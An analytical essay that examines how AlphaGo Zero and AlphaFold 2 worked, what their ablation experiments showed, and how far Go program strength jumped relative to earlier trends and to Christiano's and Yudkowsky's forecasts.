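In the older program, a network first spent about three weeks learning to predict the moves of strong amateurs and reached 57% accuracy. A copy of this network then improved for a day by playing against earlier versions of itself. DeepMind spent another week training the network that predicted winners on the improved copy's games.

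In the older AlphaGo, the improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games, but the original worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues suggested this was because humans choose from a varied range of promising moves, while the copy had learned to favor a single move. AlphaGo Zero's network instead learns to match how the search divided its visits among all the moves, which probably helps it avoid this problem.

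In a random playout, the program finishes the game from a new position with fast, crude moves and notes who wins. In DeepMind's 2016 tests, the single-machine AlphaGo had an Elo rating of 2,890 with everything included, 2,416 without the winner-predicting network, and 2,177 without playouts. Playouts therefore added about 700 points in 2016, yet AlphaGo Zero became far stronger without them. This supports the objection to Hanson that a field's apparently necessary complications can disappear, since a part can be essential only because another part isn't good enough yet.

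DeepMind made these changes over several versions. The version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 already learned to predict winners from games that the full program, including its search, had played against itself, and DeepMind repeated this process several times. Silver and colleagues call this an initial step towards AlphaGo Zero's algorithm. AlphaGo Master, which won its 60 online games in January 2017, had the same type of network and the same search and training loop as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the handcrafted inputs and the playouts. AlphaGo Zero was thus the last in a series of programs, and the public learned about most of them only when they won games.

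### The two training runs

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero from scratch twice, and its two best-known match results come from different runs. The smaller network had 20 blocks of layers and trained for three days on 4.9 million games. The larger network had 40 blocks and trained for about 40 days on 29 million games.

Thirty-six hours into its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken several months to train. After 72 hours, the two played a match under the same conditions as the Lee Sedol match, with two hours of thinking time each, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It used a single machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for running neural networks, while its opponent used 48 TPUs spread over many machines.

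The program's strength rose smoothly throughout the run. After three hours it focused greedily on capturing stones, like a human beginner. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and which groups of stones can survive, and by 70 hours it played balanced games with several fights at once. It learned things in a different order from people, picking up ladders, which human beginners learn early, much later. Someone following the run would have seen steady improvement, though very fast by the field's standards, while everyone else first heard of the program when it was already superhuman.

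The 40-day program played AlphaGo Master and won 89–11. In a separate tournament with five seconds per move, DeepMind rated the programs as follows.

| Program | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero's rating is 327 points higher than Master's. The Elo formula predicts a score of 87% for that lead, close to the actual result. The ratings are a less certain guide to how the programs compare with humans. Programs that learn by playing themselves get unrealistically high ratings if they are rated only against one another, so Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human players.

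Without search, AlphaGo Zero plays the move to which its network gives the highest probability. Playing this way, it is only slightly weaker than the complete Fan Hui version, which searched using 176 graphics chips. The move network of the 2015 AlphaGo had a rating of 1,517 on its own, so about 1,500 points of improvement came from what the network had learned. Even after 29 million games of training, a few seconds of search still finds better moves than the network does alone, adding more than 2,100 points to AlphaGo Zero's rating.

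### The comparison with human games

To test whether self-play was better than learning from people, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in a collection of amateur games. This network was stronger at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours and ended up much stronger.

The human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves, choosing the professional's move 54.3% of the time on a set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network from the three-day run. But the self-taught network was better at predicting who would win those games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (A sentence in the authors' manuscript reverses this second comparison, but the table is clear.) The self-taught network had apparently learned which positions were good without learning to play like a human, and Silver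 and colleagues thought its strategy might be qualitatively different.

Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who took the result to suggest that systems based on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward, such as winning) can do much better than systems that rely on human expertise. The experiment supports this well when the comparison is with a system that only imitates strong amateurs. It doesn't test whether starting self-play from human games is harmful. Testing that would require two programs that differ only in how they start, and DeepMind reported no such pair. The closest comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11, but Master also had different inputs and used playouts, so its loss could have other causes.

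### One idea or several

DeepMind also tested the design of the network by comparing four versions, which covered every combination of two choices. The first was whether to use an ordinary convolutional network, as in the Lee Sedol version, or a residual network. A convolutional network scans the board for local patterns, layer by layer. A residual network does the same but adds shortcuts that carry information past some of the layers, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The second choice was whether to use one network to predict both moves and winners or a separate network for each. DeepMind trained all four versions on the same two million games from an earlier AlphaGo Zero run, then had them play using AlphaGo Zero's search at five seconds per move.

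Switching to the residual network added more than 600 Elo points. Merging the two networks added about another 600, even though the merged network was slightly worse at predicting moves. Part of this second gain came from speed, because one network evaluates a position faster than two, leaving more time for search. Silver and colleagues think the more important reason is that learning both tasks together forces the network to represent the board in a way that is useful for both.

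According to the formula, a 600-point lead means winning about 97% of games, so changing the network alone had large effects. But the residual network had 39 layers in its main part and the older one had 12, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the shortcuts from that of the extra depth. All four designs also learned from games that a strong AlphaGo Zero had already played. In a real run, a worse network would have produced worse games to learn from, so the gap might have been larger.

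The fixed set of games also hides the contribution of the training loop, because even the weakest of the four designs benefited from the loop through the games it learned from. The loop's contribution therefore can't be estimated by subtracting about 1,200 points for the network design from the 1,446 points between the Lee Sedol version and the 40-day AlphaGo Zero, which would leave less than 250.

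In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) gave most of the credit to the new algorithm and said that the simpler inputs, the merged network and the lack of playouts also helped. This is plausible because the algorithm's distinctive feature, putting search inside the training loop, means the network always has a stronger player to learn from. The comparison with the human-trained network also supports this explanation, since both used the same network design. But DeepMind didn't publish a test of the 2015 training recipe with the 2017 network, which would have been the most direct check.

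Most of AlphaGo Zero's methods had precedents. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a strategy and improving it, dates from 1960 at the latest. Two earlier Go programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, had learned from self-play and reached the level of a weak amateur. Another group had trained a network for Atari games on the output of a tree search, but had not then used the network in the search. The residual network came from image recognition, and a separate project was applying a version of it to Go at about the same time as AlphaGo Zero. Its program learned only from human games and reached the level of a good amateur.

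The central idea wasn't unique to DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) mention in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that Anthony, Tian and Barber used a similar loop the same year to improve on the best programs for Hex, a simpler board game.

So AlphaGo Zero resulted from a handful of important ideas, rather than from one idea or thousands of small insights. That number is closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to what Hanson expected, at least for a narrow system. The result gives less support to the claim that a program with most of the right ideas will be nowhere near as good as one with all of them. If the losses in the ablation carried over to the 40-day program, a version without either improvement to the network would have a rating of about 4,000. It would lose nearly every game to the real AlphaGo Zero but still be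 stronger than the program that beat Lee Sedol. This estimate is only a rough guess, for the reasons above.

### What the method needs from Go

AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, but Silver and colleagues report giving it the exact rules of Go, a scoring method, and the facts that the board is a grid and that a position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. This equivalence let the program turn every position into eight for training. The developers also tuned the search settings automatically, using a network from a preliminary run.

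The search needs the rules of Go to compute exactly which position follows from each move. It examines thousands of possible continuations without playing them, which works only because the positions it computes are always correct. In most practical problems, a planner has to estimate the result of each action, and the errors accumulate as it looks further ahead.

Simulation also has to be fast and use little computing power. With about 150 turns per game and 1,600 simulations per turn, the three-day run of 4.9 million games involved more than a trillion simulations. The total computing power used, and whether others could afford to repeat the run, matter for explaining DeepMind's lead. But the run was only possible because simulating a move in Go takes almost no time or computing power. If each game had been an experiment that took one day, running them one after another would have taken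 over 13,000 years.

The third requirement is a clear winner, which took some care to define even in Go. Human players normally stop when they agree on who owns which territory, and the usual scoring rules don't give a definite result if a game ends before the boundaries are settled. A program that starts with random moves produces many such games, so DeepMind used the Tromp-Taylor rules, which can score any final position. If the score had only estimated who was ahead, the program would have learned to exploit errors in the estimate as well as to play Go.

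It also helps that both players see the whole board, so the search never has to account for hidden information. And because one player's gain is the other's loss, the program can always get an opponent of exactly its own strength by playing itself, and it can both learn from that opponent and beat it.

Go also suits convolutional networks, because a pattern of stones works in much the same way anywhere on the board and the capture rules depend on neighbouring points. Silver and colleagues point out that chess suits these networks less well, because a pawn's moves depend on where it is and a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

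### Chess and shogi

AlphaZero, the successor that DeepMind first described in December 2017, tested how much of this was specific to Go. It used the same type of network and search, with nearly all the same settings, for Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess with a larger board, in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own). DeepMind removed the rotations and reflections, which don't apply to chess, and had the program predict the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess games often end in draws. It also dropped the 55% test and kept updating a single network.

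*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gives the full results for AlphaZero. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and Elmo, the champion shogi program, after two. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo and 61% against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Repeated training runs gave similar results, so the success wasn't due to a lucky start.

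The method also worked well in chess and shogi, but its lead over existing programs varied widely. Counting draws as half, AlphaZero scored about 57% against Stockfish, which corresponds to an Elo lead of only about 50 points. Frequent draws in top-level chess compress the scale, but the lead over the shogi program Elmo was still more than 400 points, and AlphaGo Zero's lead over the Lee Sedol version was larger again. Chess programs had been superhuman for two decades, and their developers had improved them steadily. The size of the jump a new method produces depends on how good its rivals already are, as well as on the method. For predicting general AI, the strength of competing systems is therefore at least as relevant as whether a simple and powerful algorithm remains to be found.

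In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) suggested that the algorithm might be able to master any game in which the players can see the full state of the game. However, only the learning procedure carried over between games, not the skill. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game from random weights, which took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

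## How AlphaFold 2 worked and what its experiments showed

AlphaFold 2 was more complicated than its predecessor, whereas AlphaGo Zero was simpler than the programs it replaced. DeepMind designed several of AlphaFold 2's parts around facts about proteins and trained it on structures and sequences that biologists had spent decades collecting, while AlphaGo Zero generated its own training data. AlphaFold 2 therefore looks like weaker evidence than AlphaGo Zero that better design can replace accumulated knowledge.

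### What related sequences reveal about shape

A protein's shape usually evolves much more slowly than its sequence. Related proteins from different species can differ in most of their amino acids and still fold into nearly the same shape. A sequence alignment is a table of related proteins' sequences, with a row for each protein and a column for each position in the chain.

If two columns change together, the two positions may touch in the folded protein. Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *AlphaFold 2 is here* (2021) explains this with electric charges. Suppose position 12 is negative and position 87 is positive. They are far apart along the chain but next to each other once it folds, and their attraction helps hold the protein together. If a mutation makes position 12 positive, the two positions repel each other and the protein may not fold. A second mutation that makes position 87 negative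 restores the attraction, so natural selection favours it.

In a family of 1,000 related proteins, two positions might each be positively charged in half the proteins and negatively charged in the other half. If the charges at the two positions were independent, about 500 of the proteins would have opposite charges there. If 900 do, the positions probably touch. Scoring each protein +1 for like charges and −1 for opposite charges gives an average of about 0 in the first case and −0.8 in the second.

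Real alignments are harder to interpret because positions that don't touch can also change together. If position 12 touches 87 and 87 touches 140, then 12 and 140 also tend to change together. Researchers who looked for contacts this way in the 1990s had little success because their statistics were too simple. Around 2010, several groups learned to correct for misleading correlations, and the method began to work.

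### From contacts to distances

These methods predicted contacts, pairs of amino acids within about 8 ångströms of each other. A separate program then looked for a shape with those contacts. The next major advance came in 2016 from Jinbo Xu's group, according to *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) by Mohammed AlQuraishi, an academic who builds structure predictors. Xu's group used a deep residual network, the type that AlphaGo Zero later used, to process the whole table of correlations at once. This helps because contacts come in patterns. Two stretches of chain that lie side by side touch at a regular series of positions, so a weak signal for one pair is more believable when the neighbouring pairs have strong ones.

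Contacts leave out a lot, since a pair 9 ångströms apart and a pair 40 ångströms apart both count as "no contact". In 2018 Xu's group and DeepMind, apparently independently, had their networks predict distances instead. Xu's method kept only the most probable distance for each pair. The first AlphaFold kept the whole probability distribution, and Senior and colleagues (2020) describe how DeepMind built from these distributions a function that a simple procedure could minimise. Leaving out some smaller terms, the function is

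V = −Σ ln [P(d) / P_ref(d)]

The sum covers all pairs of amino acids, and d is the distance between a pair in the candidate structure. P is the probability that the network gives to that distance, and P_ref is the probability it would have for a typical pair. Suppose the network gives a pair a 60% chance of being about 8 ångströms apart, compared with 5% for a typical pair, and a 10% chance of being about 12 ångströms apart, the same as for a typical pair. The pair then contributes −ln 12, or about −2.5, at 8 ångströms and 0 at 12. Minimising V therefore favours structures that place the pair about 8 ångströms apart. If the network has no specific information about a pair, P is close to P_ref at every distance and the pair has almost no effect on the choice of structure.

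The program adjusted the shape of the chain step by step in whatever direction reduced V. DeepMind had started with more elaborate folding procedures and, according to AlQuraishi's 2018 account, discovered only halfway through CASP13 that this simple one worked just as well.

The approach had two weaknesses. The predicted distances could contradict each other, as Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi point out in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (2021). If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A can't be 15 from C, but the network could still predict this. The network also never learned from errors in the final structure, because it was trained on the accuracy of its predicted distances.

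Academics had already tried to fix the second problem by training "end to end", which means using errors in the final structure to adjust every part of the network. AlQuraishi's own model, RGN, was trained this way, as was NEMO, by John Ingraham and colleagues. Neither performed as well as the best methods, partly because they used much less information from related sequences.

### Two tables that correct each other

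AlphaFold 2 was a new design. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives the full method. AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related sequences and for known structures of similar proteins, called templates. One database, BFD, covers about 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families. AlphaFold 2 then fills in two tables. The alignment table has a row for each sequence and a column for each position. The pair table has an entry for every pair of positions, which comes to represent how they are related in space. Each entry in either table is a list of numbers that the network can revise.

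The tables pass through 48 blocks of layers, which DeepMind calls the Evoformer. Each block relies heavily on attention, an operation in which every entry collects information from other entries, with more weight on those the network scores as more relevant. In the alignment table, attention along the rows relates positions to one another, and attention down the columns relates sequences to one another.

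Information also moves between the tables. To update the pair table's entry for positions 12 and 87, the network multiplies the numbers for the two positions in each sequence and adds up the results over all the sequences. This calculation produced the −0.8 in the example with charges, but the network learns which numbers to use, so it isn't limited to charge. The pair table also influences attention along the alignment's rows. If it suggests that 12 and 87 are close, the network gives more weight to any relationship between those columns.

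Earlier methods went from the alignment to the distances in a single pass. AlphaFold 2 can make a rough estimate of the structure, use it to reinterpret the alignment, and then refine the estimate. For instance, if residues 12 and 87 touch, residues 15 and 84 may well be close too, so even a faint correlation between their columns in the alignment becomes useful evidence.

### Triangles and geometric consistency

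AlphaFold 2 deals with contradictory distances through what DeepMind calls triangle updates. To revise the entry for positions i and j, the network uses the entries for i–k and j–k for each remaining position k. If i is 5 ångströms from k and k is 6 from j, then i and j must be between 1 and 11 ångströms apart. In a protein of 300 amino acids, each pair belongs to 298 such triangles.

There are two kinds of update. One multiplies the entries for the two other sides of each triangle and adds up the products over all k, roughly

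z(i,j) ← Σ a(i,k) × b(j,k)

where a and b are numbers computed from the pair table. The other uses attention. The entry for i–j collects information from the entries for i–k, and the entry for j–k affects how much weight each one gets.

Neither update forces the distances to be consistent. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), AlQuraishi, who reviewed DeepMind's paper before publication, notes that many groups, including his own, had tried to enforce the triangle inequality mathematically. DeepMind only made it easy for the relevant entries to exchange information and let the network learn how to use it.

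Later experiments suggest that the network learned to use the triangles for this. *Match and Correct* (2026) skips the triangle updates in a trained Evoformer, first in the earliest layer and then in more and more of the layers after it. Accuracy drops suddenly when the skipping reaches about layer 30, which is also where the number of impossible triangles normally falls.

### Building the structure

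The second main part of AlphaFold 2, the structure module, converts the tables into positions in space. It treats the backbone of each amino acid as a rigid triangle with its own location and orientation. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way. The module then repeatedly moves and rotates each one, using the pair table and the alignment's first row, which represents the protein being predicted.

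The module calculates the moves using a form of attention called invariant point attention. For each amino acid, it generates points in space relative to that amino acid, and it gives more weight to amino acids whose points are close to these. The calculation gives the same answer however the whole protein is turned, so the network doesn't have to learn that a rotated protein is the same protein.

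The module ignores the chemical bonds between neighbouring amino acids so that it can move all the triangles at once. If the chain had to stay connected, moving one part would drag the rest along. Training encourages the triangles to end up properly joined. A physics program then fixes the remaining bad bonds and clashes, but this doesn't make the prediction measurably more accurate.

AlphaFold 2 next feeds its results back in and runs the whole network again, which DeepMind calls recycling. The standard setup does this three times, making four passes in total. To watch the structure develop, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module to predict a structure from the tables after each of the 48 blocks in every pass, which gave 192 intermediate structures per protein. After the first few blocks, the structures mostly improved smoothly. The network found the shape of one CASP14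 protein, LmrP, almost immediately. For ORF8, a coronavirus protein, it rearranged the parts many times and needed nearly all its layers.

### The loss function and training on its own predictions

The main training loss compares the predicted atoms with the experimental ones from the viewpoint of each amino acid in turn. In simplified form, it is the average over all amino acids i and atoms j of

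min(cap, |position of j seen from i, predicted − position of j seen from i, true|)

Suppose the network predicts both halves of a protein perfectly but joins them at the wrong angle. Measured relative to any amino acid in the first half, the atoms in that half are in the right places and those in the other half are not, but the loss caps the penalty for the misplaced atoms. The network therefore still gets credit for correct local structure. The loss also penalises mirror images, which a loss based only on distances between atoms would miss because mirroring a structure doesn't change those distances.

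DeepMind added several other losses. For one, the training procedure hides or changes some of the amino acids in the alignment, and the network has to predict the originals. This teaches the network how positions vary together without anyone choosing a statistic in advance. Another loss trains the network to estimate how accurate each part of its prediction is.

AlphaFold 2 also learned from its own predictions. DeepMind first trained a network on experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. That network predicted structures for 355,993 sequences whose structures were mostly unknown, and DeepMind kept the confident predictions. It then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from the archive. The new network received only parts of the proteins and fewer related sequences, so it had to predict the same structures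 from less information.

This resembles self-play, since the system produces much of its own training data. But the rules of Go determine who won each game, while AlphaFold 2 could check its predictions only against its own confidence, so it could not have started without experimental structures. Jumper and colleagues report high accuracy without training on predicted structures and considerably better accuracy with it. This step has remained important in later systems. For *SeedFold* (2025), removing predicted structures from the training data quickly and significantly reduced accuracy on single proteins.

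### What the ablations found

Jumper and colleagues trained versions of AlphaFold 2 with particular components removed or replaced, and tested them on 87 CASP14 protein domains (parts of proteins that fold largely independently) and 2,261 more recent structures. The changes included removing the templates, replacing the raw alignment with pairwise statistics, swapping the triangle updates for ordinary attention, and no longer using errors in the final structure to adjust the Evoformer. No version lost more than about 20 GDT points on the CASP14 domains, and they concluded that many different mechanisms contribute to the accuracy.

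AlQuraishi was most surprised that removing invariant point attention made very little difference as long as recycling remained. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), written when DeepMind had disclosed few details, he had guessed that a module of this general kind was one of four major pieces. Removing both invariant point attention and recycling caused a large drop in accuracy. It is less clear how much recycling matters by itself. AlQuraishi thought the network did almost as well without it, but a reader of his post objected that one of the two accuracy measures fell a lot, and Jumper and colleagues say that recycling "contributes markedly to accuracy".

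Removing sequence databases had a similar effect. DeepMind reran the CASP14 proteins with the same trained networks but different alignments. Leaving out BFD reduced mean accuracy by 0.4 GDT points, and leaving out MGnify, another large collection, reduced it by 0.7. Leaving out both reduced it by 6.1, more than five times the sum of the separate losses. Accuracy hardly changed for most proteins, and the average fell mainly because of a few whose scores changed by more than 20 points. Accuracy was substantially lower for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences and improved little beyond about 100, so a database matters most when it adds enough sequences to take a protein past this threshold.

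In both cases, two components could largely replace each other. The same is probably true of the two kinds of triangle update, because networks with only one kind still produced very accurate structures, though using both was better. An ablation that removes one component at a time can therefore make both components of such a pair look unimportant.

Newer research skips parts of a trained network without retraining it, which shows what the network relies on but not whether it could have learned to work without those parts. Hayes and Krishnan, in *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, applied this method to OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2, and found that a few components matter for nearly all proteins while others matter only for some. According to a summary by Paper Notes, attention down the alignment's columns is the most important attention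 component, and skipping triangle attention has a negligible effect on most proteins. *Match and Correct* found a sudden loss, but it skipped both kinds of triangle update together, so the two results are compatible.

### One breakthrough or many pieces

No single component explains the gain. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that the parts had precedents scattered around the field and that only DeepMind knew how to put them together. He was right about many of the parts. Researchers had used correlated mutations and templates for decades, RGN and NEMO had been trained end to end, and recycling and training on confident predictions both had precedents in image recognition.

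But the triangle updates, invariant point attention and main loss function were DeepMind's own, and AlQuraishi thought the system contained enough for six or seven solid machine-learning papers. The Oxford Protein Informatics Group's reviewer found no deep new insight about proteins, said that outsiders had worked out the main elements soon after CASP14, and credited the system's success to superb engineering and a great deal of trial and error. These judgements differ mostly in emphasis. Guessing a system's main elements after seeing how well it works is also much easier than deciding beforehand that they are worth building.

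The ablations give less support to another of Yudkowsky's claims, that a system with 19 of 20 necessary ideas may be far worse than one with all 20. AlphaFold 2 usually lost little accuracy when one idea was removed. But a rival in 2020 would have lacked several, and the experiments that removed two components show that losses can grow quickly when more than one is missing. Even a loss of a few points could matter a lot to a laboratory that needs accurate structural details. AlphaFold 2 is therefore consistent with a large gap between DeepMind and everyone else, but it doesn't seem to have needed every idea in place before it worked.

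AlphaFold 2 also depended heavily on what Hanson calls content. It couldn't have been trained without the archive of experimental structures, and its design includes a good deal of knowledge about geometry and evolution. But this public content doesn't explain DeepMind's lead, because its competitors could use the same archive, and several other CASP teams used BFD, which DeepMind and its collaborators had released.

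Some of AlphaFold 2's specialised parts helped it but later turned out not to be essential to the task, like the random playouts in AlphaGo. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, replaces invariant point attention with a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and gradually removes the noise, according to Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *Architectural highlights of AlphaFold3*. *SimpleFold* (2025), from researchers at Apple, also drops the pair table and the triangle updates, leaving only standard transformer layers. It is a little less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but much faster, according to another post by the Oxford group. However, OpenFold3, an open model similar to AlphaFold 3, still uses both kinds of triangle update, as *TurboPairFormer* (2026) describes.

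### Was protein folding solved?

After CASP14, many headlines said that DeepMind had solved protein folding. In his 2020 post, AlQuraishi pointed out that people use this phrase for several problems, including predicting the shape of a single chain, predicting the shape of a complex of several chains, predicting the different forms one protein can take, and explaining how a chain folds. He thought AlphaFold 2 had solved the single-chain problem for ordinary proteins with known relatives. He expected complexes, and possibly alternative forms, to need a lot more engineering but no fundamental discovery.

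Most proteins work by binding to other molecules, but AlphaFold 2 predicted one chain at a time. It often did well when the partners were copies of the same chain, but was much weaker when a protein's shape depended mainly on contact with different chains. Later versions predicted complexes of several chains directly, with mixed results. *Evaluation of AlphaFold Antibody-Antigen Modeling with Implications for Improving Predictive Accuracy* tested two of them on 39 antibody-target complexes. The top-ranked prediction was of at least medium quality in 23% of cases for version 2.2 and 36% for version 2.3. Antibodies are especially hard because an antibody and its target have no long shared history of matching mutations for an alignment to reveal.

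The review *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* (2024) explains that AlphaFold 3 extended the method to DNA, RNA and small molecules, alone and in complexes with proteins. AlphaFold 2 had handled small molecules only indirectly. It could place the amino acids around a zinc atom correctly without predicting the zinc, because it had learned from the archive what such sites look like.

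Researchers have made less progress on predicting alternative shapes. Many proteins change shape as they work, for example to let a molecule through a cell membrane. AlphaFold 2 mainly predicts one static structure, the one most likely to appear in the archive. Researchers have since built tools such as *FastConformation* (2025) to model the range of shapes a protein can take. But *Targeting the Undruggable*, a June 2026 review, still lists single static predictions as a significant limitation of AlphaFold 2's design, along with poor results for proteins with few known relatives.

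Explaining how a protein folds is a separate problem from predicting its final shape. A chain in a cell folds under physical forces, and its final shape doesn't show which parts formed first or why folding sometimes goes wrong. DeepMind's videos of the 192 intermediate structures show the network revising its prediction. They can look like a protein folding, but the chain breaks along the way, which would be impossible in a real protein. AlQuraishi wrote in 2020 that working out how proteins fold might take 5, 10 or 100 years. AlphaFold 3 doesn't address this problem, since it also predicts finished structures.

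## Go strength compared with earlier trends and forecasts

AlphaGo Zero's rating was about 3,300 Elo points above that of Crazy Stone, one of the best Go programs before AlphaGo. At the earlier rate of improvement, a gain of that size would have taken about 16 years, but it took about five. This is a large jump, but about nine-tenths of the gain came from earlier versions of AlphaGo, and the size of the jump in years depends heavily on assumptions about the earlier trend.

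### One stone a year

Katja Grace, who later ran AI Impacts, estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's own organisation, published the survey.

Programs seldom entered human tournaments before they began playing online, so figures for their early strength are largely guesses by people in the field. One exception is the Ing Cup, a computer tournament that ran until 2000. Its winner played strong young players for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. Programs improved by slightly less than a stone a year on this test, but in jumps. In one year the record went from a 17-stone handicap to 13, and in another three years it didn't change. Better data come from KGS, a server where programs play humans and are rated on the results. Zen gained close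 to one rank a year there between 2009 and 2013.

Grace also found that doubling a program's computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, and each further doubling added somewhat less. On those figures, better hardware could explain about half of the yearly progress.

The trend seems to have weakened just before AlphaGo. Christiano puts the best programs at 4 or 5 amateur dan in 2012, and Wikipedia's *AlphaGo* puts the best before AlphaGo at about 5 dan. These programs could beat professionals only with a handicap, as Zen did in 2012 and Crazy Stone in 2013. Around the time of AlphaGo's first match, other groups also began improving their programs quickly by adding neural networks. Facebook's program gained two or three ranks in a few months and reached 5 dan, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. DeepMind's published comparisons omit these newer programs,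 so they slightly exaggerate AlphaGo's lead at the time.

### How much of the rise came before AlphaGo Zero

The table compares DeepMind's ratings with those of a hypothetical program that matched Crazy Stone's strength in mid-2012 and gained 200 points a year after that. The figure for Crazy Stone is approximate and comes from DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero. The others are the tournament ratings that Silver and colleagues published in 2017.

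| Program | Date of match or announcement | Elo | Imaginary program on trend | Years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | October 2015 | 3,144 | 2,550 | 3 |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | March 2016 | 3,739 | 2,630 | 5½ |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 2,800 | 10 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | October 2017 | 5,185 | 2,950 | 11 |

AlphaGo's Fan Hui version was about 1,240 points stronger than Crazy Stone. The Lee Sedol version added 595 points, Master added 1,119, and AlphaGo Zero added the last 327, or 10% of the total gain. Master, which had learned from human games, was already about ten years ahead of the trend.

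AlphaGo Zero was a slowdown compared with DeepMind's own recent record. The company's programs gained about 1,700 Elo points in the 15 months from the Fan Hui match to Master's online games, and then 327 in the next nine months. These intervals are based on public dates, and DeepMind had probably finished AlphaGo Zero some time before it published the paper. The way AlphaGo Zero learned was new and important, but any evidence from Go of a sudden rise in strength comes mostly from its predecessors.

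### Christiano's estimate

In September 2021, during a written discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano calculated how far DeepMind had got ahead of the trend. He calls the program "AlphaZero", but he cites the AlphaGo Zero paper, and the rating gap he uses matches the version in that paper that was trained for 40 days.

He first made the estimate in stones. He estimated that the Fan Hui version was 4 or 5 stones stronger than the programs of 2012, with one of those stones coming from more computing power during play. Since about four years had passed, this looked close to the trend. AlphaGo Zero was about 8 stones stronger still, which put DeepMind 7 to 10 stones ahead. He attributed about 3 of these to computing power and concluded that DeepMind was 6 years ahead of schedule, then reduced this to 5 because he thought DeepMind's way of calculating ratings overstated the margin.

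After Yudkowsky objected to the use of stones, Christiano did the calculation again in Elo points. He put the earlier rate at about 200 points a year and AlphaGo Zero's lead over the programs of 2012 at about 3,200 points:

years ahead = 3,200 / 200 − 5 = 11

He subtracted at least 2 years for hardware and an unstated amount for the inflated ratings that programs get from playing copies of themselves, which left 7 to 9 years. In a later note, he said his best guess was 10 years, which was "just a lot bigger than 5". He didn't explain why this was above his earlier range, but perhaps he came to think the deductions were too large.

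The hardware deduction is plausible. Two years at 200 points a year is 400 points, or four doublings of computing power at Grace's 100 points per doubling. Christiano therefore in effect assumed that AlphaGo Zero used about 16 times as much computing power during play as a program on the old trend would have used by 2017. Grace's figure came from older programs, but AlphaGo responded to hardware in a similar way. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) reproduces a graph by Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, in which exponential growth in AlphaGo's hardware gives at most linear growth in its rating. Christiano made no deduction for the computing power that DeepMind spent on training.

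Rating inflation is harder to judge, and it matters most for the 1,446 points above the Lee Sedol version, where AlphaGo programs mostly played each other. Master's 60 straight wins against professionals provide a rough check. A player who wins 95% of games would win 60 in a row about one time in 20, and a 95% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 510 points under the Elo formula. So Master was probably at least 510 points better than its human opponents.

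According to *Truth from Zero* (2017), AlphaGo Zero's rating was more than 1,500 points above those of the best humans, so the best humans were rated a little below 3,700. If Master was only 510 points better than them, its true rating was about 4,200, and AlphaGo Zero's was about 4,500. Christiano's formula then still gives a jump of 8 years, instead of 11, before any deduction for hardware. This estimate is deliberately low, because a 60–0 score is just as compatible with a much larger gap.

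### How the earlier rate changes the answer

The rate of 200 points a year is a rough estimate, so the next table repeats the calculation with other rates, keeping the 3,200-point gain and the five-year period. The last column uses a fixed 400 points for Christiano's hardware deduction.

| Earlier rate (Elo per year) | Years of progress | Years ahead | Years ahead after hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
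| 150 | 21 | 16 | 14 |
| 200 | 16 | 11 | 9 |
| 230 | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| 300 | 11 | 6 | 4 |

The 230 row corresponds to one stone a year, using DeepMind's conversion. Someone who gives much weight to the lull before AlphaGo might prefer 150, and someone impressed by the improvement of Zen and Facebook's program might prefer 300. So the same ratings can put Go clearly above or well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

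The size of the lead also depends on the starting date. Christiano dates the level of the old programs to 2012, but Crazy Stone and Zen were still the strongest commercial programs when DeepMind tested AlphaGo against them in 2015. If the count starts in 2015, AlphaGo Zero made 16 years of progress in about two, a lead of 14 years. Christiano's choice is probably better, at least by AI Impacts' rules, which don't count catching up after a stall as part of a jump. But the leading programs may have improved very little during about three of the five years he subtracts.

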